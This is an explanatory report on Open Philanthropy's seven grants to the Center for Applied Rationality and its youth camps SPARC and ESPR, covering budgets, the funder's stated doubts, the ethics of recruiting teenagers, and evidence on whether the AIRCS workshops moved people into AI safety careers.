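# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC

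## What did Open Philanthropy pay for, and how much?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches techniques for reasoning and decision-making at residential workshops. Between 2016 and 2022, the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended seven grants to CFAR, totaling $4,314,000. A little over half was for CFAR's own work, and the rest was for two summer camps for mathematically gifted teenagers that operated legally under CFAR: the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) in the United States, and a European camp on the same model that later became the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR).

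### The funder and the recipient

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017, after it had recommended the first three of the seven grants. On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) linked the change to a plan to advise many more donors besides Good Ventures.

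Open Philanthropy's staff investigate possible grants and decide which to recommend, but the money usually comes from elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* explains that most recommendations go to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which is an account at a public charity that pays out grants on the donors' advice. Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of the money in that fund. Some recommendations go straight to Good Ventures, and in some cases Open Philanthropy's own nonprofit arm pays. All seven CFAR grants also appear in the Good Ventures database, and Good Ventures notes that the grants it funds on Open Philanthropy's recommendation are generally listed by both organizations. Open Philanthropy therefore decided to back the CFAR grants, and the money very probably came from Tuna and Moskovitz.

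Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012 as an offshoot of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, also in Berkeley, is a nonprofit that does research in mathematics and computer science to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Both organisations have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Open Philanthropy mainly hoped that CFAR's workshops would bring able people into that movement and into work on problems such as AI risk.

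### What happens at a workshop and at the camps

CFAR's standard "mainline" workshop lasts about four and a half days and takes applicants from any field. According to CFAR's *Sample Schedule*, participants write a "bugs list" on the evening before the first full day, listing problems in their own lives that they would like to solve. The classes use these lists as practice material. In goal factoring, participants break down something they do into the aims it is meant to serve and check whether it serves each one. In pair debugging, two people work on each other's problems. In an optional evening lab, participants run small experiments on their own inhibitions, such as singing in public or asking a stranger for something, to find out what really happens. The schedule is for CFAR's current workshops, but according to *More details on CFAR’s new workshops* these units all come from the older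 curriculum, so participants in the grant years would have recognised them.

One technique that CFAR developed itself is double crux, a method for handling disagreements. A reason for a belief is a crux if the person would change their mind on learning that the reason was false. Suppose two town councillors disagree about closing the main shopping street to cars. The first supports the closure because she expects it to bring more shoppers on foot, and she would drop the plan if she learned that the shops would lose trade. The second opposes it because he thinks the shops would lose trade, and he would vote for it if he learned that they wouldn't. The effect on trade is a crux for both of them, so they can set aside their other arguments and look at takings in towns that have already closed a street. If they find no shared crux at first, they look for one among the reasons behind their reasons.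 The method works better for disputes about what will happen than for disputes about what matters.

SPARC shares some of this material but admits a much narrower group of students. Andrew Critch wrote in *SPARC 2013 Curriculum Development Workshop* that CFAR organised the camp with Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, two doctoral students who had competed in the International Math Olympiad. The camp first ran in 2012. During the grant years it was a free two-week program for high school students, many of them top scorers in national or international mathematics contests.

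Evan Chen, a student at the camp in 2013 and 2014 and a counselor in 2015, described it in *Things SPARC*. Students took technical classes on subjects such as Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, as well as classes on posture and "aversion factoring", which meant working out why one avoids something like exercise and then fixing the cause. Chen's year also learned to climb trees to practise expanding their comfort zones. In 2018 Chen added a warning that the camp had changed direction substantially since 2015, so the account is a better guide to what Open Philanthropy first saw than to what it later funded. According to the organisers in Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)*, the 2026 camp takes about 30 students for ten days and includes classes on AI safety, financial markets and type theory.

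The European camp started smaller, as an eight-day pilot called EuroSPARC that CFAR ran in the summer of 2016. By 2017 its successor, ESPR, was a two-week workshop for about 40 students aged 16 to 19. Open Philanthropy described its curriculum as mostly connected to science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

### Why camp money went to CFAR

A small project is often not a legal entity, so it cannot easily receive a charitable grant. An established charity can act as its fiscal sponsor, accepting the money on its behalf and handling the legal and financial administration, as CFAR did for SPARC. In its financial overview for 2018 and 2019, CFAR explained that SPARC, ESPR and LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, were legally part of CFAR but had independent funding and management. CFAR left their finances out of its own reported income and spending. So CFAR could not spend a grant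 it received for SPARC on its own workshops.

CFAR and SPARC were less clearly separated in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016) listed five key people at the camp, which had no full-time staff. Four were volunteers, and the fifth was Anna Salamon, CFAR's executive director. The grant was partly meant to hire a logistics manager for SPARC, who would work for CFAR and report to its management. CFAR and SPARC would split the manager's salary and working time equally.

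### The seven grants

The table shows the grants that Open Philanthropy lists under CFAR's name, divided by program. The award dates come from the Good Ventures database.

| Award date | Grant | Period | CFAR's own work | SPARC | European camp | Total |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| May 2016 | SPARC | 2 years | – | $304,000 | – | $304,000 |
| July 2016 | General support | 2 years | $915,000 | – | $120,000 | $1,035,000 |
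| May 2017 | ESPR | 2 years | – | – | $340,000 | $340,000 |
| January 2018 | General support | 2 years | $1,000,000 | – | – | $1,000,000 |
| January 2018 | SPARC | 2 years | – | $560,000 | – | $560,000 |
| February 2020 | General support | about 1 year | $375,000 | – | – | $375,000 |
| August 2022 | SPARC | 2 years | – | $700,000 | – | $700,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$2,290,000** | **$1,564,000** | **$460,000** | **$4,314,000** |

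CFAR's own work accounts for 53 per cent of the total, SPARC for 36 per cent and the European camp for 11 per cent. The European share includes $120,000 from the 2016 general support grant, so it can't be worked out from the grants' titles alone.

That grant has the most detailed published budget of the seven. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* shows that CFAR planned to put $720,000 over two years into organisational improvements, though a recipient may normally spend "general support" on any of its work. The improvements included higher salaries for existing staff, an executive assistant, a dedicated operations hire, outsourced accounting, and relief for senior staff from selling workshop places. Another $100,000 was for scholarships for workshop participants, and $95,000 was for CFAR's half of the logistics manager's salary and benefits, for a total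 of $915,000. The grant was for "workshops and organizational improvements", and nearly four fifths of CFAR's own share was for the improvements.

The $120,000 grant for EuroSPARC covered instructor pay, plus travel and program costs for ten instructors and roughly 20 students. That is about $6,000 per student for eight days, although CFAR set aside part of the money for unexpected costs or its own general use. The camp was free for students. The following year's ESPR grant was $340,000 over two years, or $4,250 per student per summer, assuming the planned 40 students and no other income.

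The 2018 renewal was $1,000,000 for general support, and the 2020 grant of $375,000 was an exit grant, a last payment to give CFAR time to find other funders. CFAR put Open Philanthropy's support at about $500,000 a year from 2016 to 2019, which is close to the $479,000 annual average of the two general grants for those years, excluding the EuroSPARC money. If the grant money arrived evenly, Open Philanthropy supplied between a fifth and a quarter of CFAR's income of about $2.2 million in 2018, and about a third of the roughly $1.5 million it took in during the first eleven months of 2019. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another funder of work on catastrophic risks, was a larger donor in 2018. It provided half of CFAR's income that year, including $800,000 towards the purchase of a permanent workshop venue in Bodega Bay.

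Open Philanthropy's first grant for SPARC provided $137,000 for 2016 and $167,000 for 2017, well above the roughly $90,000 the camp had spent in 2015. The money was for the logistics manager, alumni events, travel and contingencies, and it allowed SPARC to put corporate donations into a reserve, which it had lacked. The yearly average rose from $152,000 under the first grant to $280,000 under the 2018 renewal and $350,000 under the 2022 grant. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2018) lists the renewal as support for "SPARC and related activities". SPARC's organisers now put the cost of running the camp at $100,000 to $150,000 a year. The later grants must therefore have paid for much more than the two-week camp, or for a more expensive camp than the present one, but no published budget shows which.

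Open Philanthropy now files all seven grants under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, its program for increasing the number of people who work on threats such as pandemics and advanced AI. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* (2016) instead described the grant as one of a few supporting organisations within the effective altruism community, and Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* (2018) placed the renewal within work "aimed at growing and empowering" that community. Only the description of the last grant, Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* (2022), uses the newer label. Open Philanthropy says the team behind the program used to be called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", longtermism being the view that the long-run future deserves much more moral weight than it usually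 gets. The new label changes the emphasis but is still accurate, since both of Open Philanthropy's 2016 write-ups mention risks from advanced AI.

### Money that came by other routes

Open Philanthropy spent more on these programs than the seven grants. Starting in 2018, MIRI and CFAR jointly ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of four-day workshops to recruit and train technical people. None of Open Philanthropy's listed grants to CFAR were earmarked for AIRCS, so any support through CFAR came from general funds, which paid CFAR's staff.

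MIRI's grants are a closer match. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended two years of general support for MIRI, and that November it raised the total to $2,652,500. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists "computer scientist workshops" and a summer fellows program among the activities this money would support. It does not mention AIRCS by name, but it is hard to see what else the workshops could be. The summer program is presumably the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), a longer course of research and recruitment that MIRI also ran with CFAR. MIRI reimbursed CFAR for its work on both programs, and at the start of December 2019 CFAR was expecting about $215,000 from MIRI for that work.

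The other grants to MIRI are less specific. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a grant of $3,750,000 over three years, mostly for salaries, intended to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. A further $7,703,750 in 2020 was for research and related activities in general. Open Philanthropy also recommended $150,000 for a MIRI retraining project, separate from AIRCS, which paid stipends to programmers who wanted three to six months to move into AI safety. Some of Open Philanthropy's money almost certainly reached the AIRCS workshops through MIRI, but the amount is impossible to work out because general support is mixed with a charity's other income.

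Both camps eventually received direct grants. ESPR left CFAR in 2019. According to FABRIC, which now runs the camp, Jan Kulveit became director that year and a new organisation took over operations. Open Philanthropy then recommended a grant of $510,000 over two years directly to ESPR. It announced the grant in the third quarter of 2019, and its database, which is ordered by date, lists it among that July's grants. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* (2024) records a direct grant of $180,000 to SPARC in August 2024, which was another exit grant. These two grants total $690,000, in addition to the $4,314,000.

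A third direct grant was much larger than the first two. Some time after the 2019 award, Open Philanthropy recommended $4,715,000 to ESPR, the European camp, for general support, including an alumni residency program in London. ESPR had accounted for about a ninth of the money that went through CFAR, but this one grant was larger than the total CFAR and both camps had received in all seven.

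## Why did Open Philanthropy fund an organisation whose management it doubted?

In explaining its 2016 general support grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that CFAR's management and operations were "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees". It still recommended just over $1 million because it believed that the workshops were already drawing able people into work it cared about, and that money could fix CFAR's organisational problems.

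Nick Beckstead led the investigation, which consisted largely of conversations with Anna Salamon and other contacts in effective altruism. Someone else wrote the public summary, and CFAR's staff reviewed it before publication. The criticism remained after that review, so it was probably no harsher than Open Philanthropy's private view. However, the summary may leave out reasons that mattered to Beckstead.

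### The argument for the grant

Open Philanthropy reasoned that CFAR's workshops introduce talented people to effective altruism, or strengthen ties they already have. Some of these people then change their career plans, in some cases to work on the risks of advanced AI. CFAR could do more of this, but its fundraiser in the winter of 2015 had gone badly and left it with very small reserves. A grant would pay for new staff and better systems, which would make CFAR better run and help it carry out its mission more effectively.

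The weakest part of the case for the grant is the assumption that money would improve CFAR's management, since a badly run organisation can also spend a large grant badly. *Metrics and Milestones*, the plan CFAR gave the funder, gives a reason to think it could. Without a grant, CFAR's executives would spend much of their time selling workshop places, and fixing its administration would have to wait. CFAR expected to reach about 15 per cent of its targets without the grant and 80 per cent with it.

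CFAR made those forecasts about itself as a grant applicant. They are plausible if it lacked time, but much less so if it lacked managerial skill. In its announcement of the award, *Grant from Open Philanthropy Project*, CFAR conceded that it should probably have done some of the work before. Open Philanthropy also thought no other donor was likely to pay for organisational improvements on this scale, so they would probably not have happened without its grant.

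### The Future of Life Institute, MIRI's recruits and Wave

Open Philanthropy cited three examples of the workshops changing what people did: the founding of the Future of Life Institute, the researchers MIRI had hired through its summer program, and a start-up called Wave. It claimed only that these cases "plausibly demonstrate" the effect.

The best supported of the cases is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival. *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR 2017), published six months after the grant, describes it at length. Four of FLI's five founders were CFAR alumni. Victoria Krakovna had attended a forerunner of the workshops in 2011 and then joined a Boston group interested in rationality. Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark came to a workshop in March 2013 and met the Boston group that autumn.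 FLI started the following March, and some of its volunteers came from a house that members of the group shared. Its conference in January 2015 led to a $10 million grant from Elon Musk for AI safety research, to which Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. Tegmark called CFAR "instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute".

Krakovna was more guarded, guessing that without the rationality community FLI would probably not have taken the form it did and the conference might not have happened, but that some of the founders would most likely have started a similar project. Tallinn, Tegmark and the fifth founder, Anthony Aguirre, had already worked together on a conference in 2011. CFAR therefore seems to have given contacts and confidence to people who were already worried, which could still matter a great deal if it led to the 2015 conference. However, these accounts come from people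 friendly to CFAR, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* records that FLI recommended $111,757 for a CFAR workshop in 2015.

The causal link is easier to trace for MSFP, MIRI's summer program, which CFAR ran for three weeks in July 2015 with MIRI's money. Scott Garrabrant, a graduate student in mathematics, arrived undecided between MIRI and a postdoc. He left committed to MIRI, finished his doctorate in five months and started work there in December. He guessed that without CFAR he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc.

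The value of such a hire depended on the value of MIRI's research. When Open Philanthropy decided to make the CFAR grant, it guessed that recruiting for MIRI might be quite valuable. By the time it published its reasons for the grant, it had completed an evaluation of MIRI and had "a substantially lower estimate" of that value, though it remained quite unsure. For the evaluation, Open Philanthropy had asked its technical advisers and eight outside academics to review recent MIRI results. It judged the total output comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It also thought, more tentatively, that MIRI's main line of research had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work it might fund. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, and recommended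 $500,000 instead.

The estimate looked less certain in 2017, when Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had given a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Logical induction concerns how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. According to CFAR, Garrabrant, an MSFP recruit, was primarily responsible for the work that improved Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI. But Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, and Garrabrant would probably have ended up at MIRI anyway.

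Wave is the weakest case. The company made it cheaper to send money home to Kenya from abroad, and Open Philanthropy reported that its founder considered CFAR influential in its success. In *Lincoln Quirk*, a short profile on an effective altruism website, Wave's co-founder says he was already running start-ups when a 2013 gathering of about 50 effective altruists in Oakland prompted him to build something for the world's poorest people. The profile doesn't mention CFAR, but it is short, and Open Philanthropy may have been citing the other founder, Drew Durbin. The business did succeed, and Y Combinator's *Sendwave* lists a $500 million acquisition deal in 2020. But helping an existing founder succeed is different from bringing someone into a new career, and remittances have nothing to do with AI risk.

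All of these are successes noticed afterwards, without a count of the participants whose plans stayed the same. Open Philanthropy's follow-up questions suggest that it saw this gap. It wanted to know how many plan changes CFAR's alumni had made, which were the most significant, and whether groups working on AI risk had found staff or donors through CFAR.

### The doubts

Open Philanthropy had seen only limited improvement at CFAR over the previous two years, with the possible exception of its work on MSFP. MSFP was some evidence of competence, since CFAR had run a program that did what MIRI wanted, but it didn't show whether MIRI was the right employer to recruit for.

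Open Philanthropy's other worry was that CFAR might mainly attract people without a background in AI or machine learning. It wanted more people with that background to work on AI risk, and was "highly uncertain" how valuable people without it would be. Garrabrant, for example, came from mathematics and joined a highly theoretical research program. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that this program was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. A workshop could therefore move a gifted person into AI safety and still add little to the research Open Philanthropy most wanted.

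### What CFAR had to do for a renewal

CFAR planned to spend the grant as follows.

| Use | Year one | Year two |
|---|---:|---:|
| Organisational improvements | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Workshop scholarships | $100,000 | – |
| EuroSPARC 2016 | $120,000 | – |
| Half of a new staff member's pay and benefits | $47,500 | $47,500 |
| **Total** | **$627,500** | **$407,500** |

Open Philanthropy was mostly paying for administration, in the hope that better workshops would follow. About 70 per cent of the grant was for organisational improvements, which made up 88 per cent of the second year's budget. Less than a tenth was for scholarships, all of it in the first year, and the second year's budget contained nothing for the European camp either. Open Philanthropy planned to ask how impressive the scholarship holders were and whether they would have come without the money.

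It set out what it would look for after the first year when deciding on a renewal:

- published measures of CFAR's impact, especially significant plan changes among its alumni
- better accounting and financial reports
- quarterly updates to supporters, quarterly financial reports to the board, and annual reviews and plans on CFAR's website
- better fundraising, for example through an improved donor database, closer relationships with top donors and open-house events

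CFAR had written much of this list itself, after consulting MIRI, which had already been through a similar overhaul. In CFAR's own, more detailed version, it aimed within six months to have figures for its fundraising and rate of spending that were no more than a month old. By then it also aimed to be tracking participants' satisfaction, changes of plan and personal effectiveness, as well as the staff hours each workshop took. Within a year, everyone would know what each employee was responsible for, and software would handle chores such as making name badges. These were basic targets for a four-year-old organisation, and they show its condition more clearly than the general remarks about management do.

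CFAR could meet most of the targets even if no participant changed career. Publishing measures of impact came closest to testing the workshops, but CFAR could meet that target even if the results were disappointing. Open Philanthropy did say it hoped to see alumni doing "highly impactful work" by the end of the year. CFAR could also earn a renewal through unexpected achievements, if Open Philanthropy considered them important enough.

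When Open Philanthropy recommended renewing CFAR's general support in January 2018, it judged that CFAR had "largely met its milestones for organizational improvement". It did not say which milestones CFAR had met. The dates in Timelines Wiki suggest that "largely" was fair. CFAR published case studies of its alumni in January 2017, but it did not publish its impact report and a retrospective on the year until that December, about five months after the deadline for publishing its metrics. Timelines Wiki found no annual review for 2016. Pete Michaud replaced Salamon as executive director at the end of 2016, and CFAR changed its executive director again in February 2018, a month after the renewal.

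Under the 2016 terms, CFAR could meet much of the standard for renewal by keeping better books and reporting more often. The renewal set a harder test: Open Philanthropy would judge CFAR mainly on whether it provided "adequate evidence" that its programs led to improved careers. Open Philanthropy did not define how much evidence would be adequate.

### The separate case for SPARC

Open Philanthropy had already written about CFAR's management two months before the general support grant, when it explained its first grant for SPARC. It found the camp's impact difficult to assess, because the program was young and its participants were still at school. It made the grant because the students were unusually talented and it thought very highly of several of the instructors.

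Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt were among those instructors, and also among the technical advisers for Open Philanthropy's MIRI evaluation that year. Open Philanthropy therefore had good grounds for its opinion of them, but it was judging people it had worked with. It also had its own reason to want a paid logistics manager at the camp, because several of the people handling travel and bookings did other work that it considered important, and it wanted them to have more time for that.

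The camp was in no obvious danger without the grant. FLI had promised about $30,000 a year for the next two years, roughly a third of the camp's 2015 spending, and the camp also had some corporate funding. Steinhardt, who led the corporate fundraising, told Open Philanthropy that without the grant SPARC could not pay its half of the manager's costs, and that he would have to spend more time looking for sponsors and might not find enough. So the grant mainly saved the volunteers' time, provided a cash reserve and made the camp less reliant on a few individuals.

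Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that CFAR would supervise the new manager. It was "somewhat concerned" that this might limit the manager's effectiveness, and it planned to ask who was supervising the person and how well. The general support grant that followed was partly an attempt to improve CFAR's management.

Open Philanthropy gave fewer reasons for funding the European camp. It believed the 2016 pilot was unlikely to go ahead without its support. It planned to ask afterwards whether the students were good, whether they enjoyed themselves and whether SPARC's instructors thought the pilot had succeeded. It expected the longer camp it funded in 2017 to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact".

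Open Philanthropy's hopes for SPARC shifted over the years. In 2016 it was especially interested in greater awareness of effective altruism and of issues important to that community, including the risks of advanced AI. In 2018 it repeated this hope almost word for word but left out AI. The omission may mean little, since Open Philanthropy referred readers to the 2016 explanation for its reasons. By 2022 the aim had moved from awareness to action. The description Good Ventures published expressed the belief that SPARC could encourage students to "work on projects and pursue ideas" related to effective altruism and longtermism.

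### Should anyone recruit teenagers for a cause?

These hopes raise an ethical problem that mostly doesn't arise in the adult workshops. A 16-year-old at a free residential camp is surrounded by older people who are very good at what the student most admires. If those people also share a view about which careers matter, the student may adopt it without much chance to compare it with others. SPARC also had a purpose beyond education. In the summary of its 2015 grant to the camp, which Open Philanthropy quoted, FLI described a program that emphasised choosing a high-impact career, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration".

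*The road you might want to take*, a first-person essay about Leaf and Non-Trivial, British programs for teenagers similar to SPARC, describes the appeal of effective altruism. The writer came across it while struggling with what life would look like after school, and a community of people doing something impactful "sounded like a no-brainer". The writer fears that students in such programs will find that promise too attractive to weigh properly. The same argument applies to SPARC.

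In 2021, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for programs aimed at people aged 15 to 25 and named SPARC and ESPR as examples. It argued that younger people are more open to new ideas because they have made fewer commitments, and that those who hear about effective altruism before university can choose their degree with it in mind. It had surveyed about 200 people, most of whom had recently made career changes it approved of. On average, they had first encountered these ideas at 20, and they thought 16 would have been the best age. About a quarter had encountered them by 18, although few projects were aimed at that age group. Some other projects in schools had reported less success, but Open Philanthropy considered them too loosely targeted to be strong evidence about camps like SPARC.

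The survey is poor evidence on the ethical question. It was invitation-only, and Open Philanthropy sent most of the invitations to people it or its advisers already knew. People who have built a career around an idea tend to wish they had found it sooner. Someone who took up effective altruism at 16 and came to regret it would probably not have been invited.

Open Philanthropy did address the objection more directly. It called this "a sensitive area" and acknowledged that such programs could do harm by putting young people in situations where they might have bad experiences. It especially encouraged projects whose staff knew how to discuss new ideas with young people while respecting their intellectual autonomy, and it referred applicants to a team at the Centre for Effective Altruism for advice on the risks. But it set no minimum standard of supervision in the call. Rose and Bergal note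 that other funding programs have since replaced the call.

The danger of bad experiences was real. In 2018 CFAR faced criticism for how it handled allegations of sexual harassment and manipulative behaviour against a member of its wider community. CFAR had let this man assist at ESPR, which it later judged unwise, although it did not believe any student had been harmed.

Respect for autonomy is a better answer to the worry about influence, provided the camps practise it. A student who comes home from SPARC with more probability theory and no interest in effective altruism has still gained something, and the 2021 call treated SPARC as less openly longtermist than a summer school it proposed for Oxford. But a softer message makes a camp's purpose harder for students to see. To its credit, Open Philanthropy published its hopes for SPARC from the first grant onwards, but few 16-year-olds read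 a funder's grant pages before applying to a maths camp. Telling applicants and their parents who pays for the camp and what the funder hopes it will achieve would take very little effort and meet much of the objection.

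## What did the workshops achieve, and how good is the evidence?

By the end of 2019, CFAR credited workshops with a part in at least 15 careers in technical AI safety research. A year later, an Open Philanthropy survey found that CFAR had mattered to some of the people whose careers the funder valued most. Both findings rest largely on participants' own accounts, and neither shows how many participants would have entered the field anyway.

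### How AIRCS worked

MIRI and CFAR started the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops in February 2018. The workshops also took mathematicians, physicists and others with strong technical skills. The organisers recruited largely from communities whose way of thinking they thought suited the problem. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* gives functional programmers, who write software in a style close to mathematics, as an example. Participants attended for free, and the organisers paid for their travel from anywhere in the world. They met at MIRI's office in Berkeley and drove two hours to CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, a former bed-and-breakfast, for four days of classes, discussions and walks.

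In its progress report, CFAR (2019) described the AIRCS curriculum as roughly half reasoning techniques and half the alignment problem (how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The first half included double crux and other material from the mainline workshops. The second covered forecasting, disagreements about where the technical difficulties lie, and possible lines of research. MIRI then followed up with participants who interested it. MIRI (2019) told donors that its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS, which it had run eight times that year and planned to run ten times in 2020. Other participants came back for an alumni workshop or attended several times while they learned more about the field. The last workshops took place in early 2020, before the pandemic.

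MSFP was older and longer than AIRCS, and MIRI made it more mathematical. In August 2019, 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers spent two weeks at the Bodega Bay house attempting their own research, and they published some of their ideas on LessWrong. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) asked for people with "a serious interest" in alignment research, whereas AIRCS also welcomed people who had never thought about it.

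AIRCS took about a third of CFAR's staff time from 2018. AIRCS and MSFP together made up about half of CFAR's workshop output in 2018 and 2019. CFAR kept its total number of workshop days roughly constant over this period, so AIRCS mostly replaced other workshops.

CFAR had some evidence in favour of the switch. CFAR (2017) had estimated in its impact report that participants in AI-focused programs gained about 3.3 times as much "expected impact" as participants in mainline workshops. The figure is the midpoint of two estimates, 2.9 and 3.7, which divide the credit differently for people who attended several programs. But people who apply to an AI program are already more likely to end up in AI safety, so some of the gap must come from who applied and whom CFAR admitted.

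### A rejected candidate's account

Arthur Milchior's *AIRCS Workshop* (2020) describes the program from a job applicant's perspective. Milchior, a logician and former researcher in France, applied to MIRI after seeing a Facebook post that urged software engineers in effective altruism to do so. He took an online quiz, had two hour-long calls and did a well-paid two-day programming task. He told his interviewer that he wasn't convinced MIRI's work was important. MIRI invited him to AIRCS before making a decision.

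Several workshop exercises asked participants to work on a personal problem, and his biggest was that he needed a job. The staff helping him with it might later give MIRI their opinion of him. He also took part in several sessions of circling, a group exercise in which people try to describe what they are feeling as they talk. He understood that he was supposed to be as honest as possible in front of people who were considering him for an internship. He enjoyed much of the stay, but left without knowing what he could concretely do about alignment or why the staff thought the danger so great. MIRI turned him down half a week later.

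Buck Shlegeris, the recruiter, replied under the post, disputing Milchior's description of circling and several of the remarks he attributed to staff. Milchior conceded that he had misremembered parts of those four days. They largely agreed on the main complaint. Shlegeris called the situation "indeed awkward" and confirmed that the workshop had decided the matter. He had guessed that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI immediately, and had invited him as a gamble. Anna Salamon added that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI, and that she considered it a good outcome when someone learned there that AI safety didn't suit them. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to both the criticism and the replies.

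The number of AIRCS graduates MIRI hired partly reflects its own hiring procedure, because it used the workshop as a stage in hiring. Milchior, for example, had discovered MIRI through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, and applied before anyone invited him to a workshop. If MIRI had hired him, he would have been an AIRCS graduate with a job in AI safety.

He also wondered why a short workshop on AI spent so much time on circling. In CFAR's *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a public question session, a staff member explained that many promising people seemed bad at imagining what others were feeling, and that early hunches in research are often hard to put into words. A long-standing participant objected there that CFAR explored many such practices without producing evidence that outsiders could check. Salamon welcomed the criticism and said CFAR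 already intended to move in that direction. She later wrote in *Comment reply* that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with problems like AI risk. The workshops could still have changed careers, since four days with MIRI's researchers could persuade someone even if the reasoning classes did little.

### CFAR's count of careers

In an August 2019 newsletter, CFAR (2019) reported that eight AIRCS alumni had found new full-time jobs in AI safety, and that roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial role. By December the count was 12 graduates who had taken technical safety jobs or internships, with a "non-trivial causal role" for AIRCS in nine cases. The figures of about four and nine aren't directly comparable, because the December count included internships and used a lower standard for the workshops' role. Three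 of the 12 had since left their positions, two of which were internships. MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates, and others had gone to OpenAI's alignment team, the research nonprofit Ought, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford.

CFAR did not compare these numbers with total attendance. According to a staff comment under *AIRCS Workshop*, there were about nine workshops a year with about 15 participants each, or roughly 250 places by the end of 2019. About one place in 28 therefore led to a safety job or internship that CFAR credited partly to the workshop. The share of people is somewhat higher because some came more than once, and CFAR expected more alumni to enter the field after a couple of years. Even 4 per cent could be an excellent result for a four-day event, if those people would not otherwise have gone into safety work.

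CFAR also looked across the field, counting 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop of some kind, and workshops seemed to have played a non-trivial causal role in at least 15 of their careers.

Although 58 per cent had attended a workshop, CFAR claimed to have influenced the careers of only 23 per cent. It claimed no effect on the other 23 attendees, though it may have missed some people it did influence. Attendance would be high even if the workshops changed nobody's plans, because CFAR had grown out of MIRI, most of MIRI's staff had been to a workshop, and people who worry about AI risk tend to go to the same events. Some may have attended after choosing their careers.

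By December 2019 Open Philanthropy had recommended $1,915,000 for CFAR's own work, or about $128,000 for each of the 15 careers, but that figure would be misleading as a cost per career. Some of the 15 may have attended before the first grant in 2016, as Scott Garrabrant and Victoria Krakovna did. Other donors supplied most of CFAR's income. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), for instance, lists an unrestricted $150,000. MIRI paid for part of AIRCS, probably with some of Open Philanthropy's money. Calculating a real cost per researcher would require knowing which workshops the grants made possible and how many people entered the field only because of them.

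### Would they have joined anyway?

CFAR admitted that it could not say with any confidence what its workshops had achieved. It wrote that even in the clearest cases, neither its staff nor the participants were good at predicting what would have happened without CFAR.

A simple count of participants who joined MIRI doesn't show how likely they were to join anyway, but some participants made guesses. Patrick LaVictoire, who joined in 2015, told CFAR that its existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30 per cent to about 60 per cent, though he didn't expect to be well calibrated on such a question. Jessica Taylor, who joined the same year, thought she would more likely than not have ended up at MIRI eventually without CFAR, and put the chance that she wouldn't have at between 10 and 50 per cent.

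LaVictoire and Taylor count as two in a tally of careers in which CFAR played a role. By their own estimates, CFAR added 0.3 of a researcher in LaVictoire's case and 0.1 to 0.5 in Taylor's, for a total of 0.4 to 0.8, plus whatever Taylor achieved by starting earlier. If the 15 careers were similar, CFAR's contribution would be three to six additional researchers. Two people whom CFAR chose for its case studies cannot establish the true average, but their estimates show that it could be well below one additional researcher per career.

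The effect may also be larger. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought the institute was so short of talent between 2013 and 2016 that if one of its researchers hadn't joined, its team would most likely have been smaller. Recruits also bring in other recruits. Benya Fallenstein decided to join MIRI after a 2013 workshop helped her work out why leaving her doctorate felt so bad. She then asked about Soares, who expected he would otherwise have taken at least a couple more years to get involved. CFAR guessed that about half of its total impact came from effects other than career changes, such as better thinking about existential risk and useful friendships, but nobody has a good way to check this.

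CFAR described its method more thoroughly in its 2017 impact report than it did for the 2019 figures. It classified 159 of 894 alumni as having increased their expected impact, which meant that they were on a valuable path, that this path was substantially better than their old one, and that CFAR had played a significant role. The category was broad, since 32 of the 159 were mainly donors, for whom $5,000 could be enough to qualify, and 13 had worked for CFAR or the camps. About half of the alumni never answered the survey.

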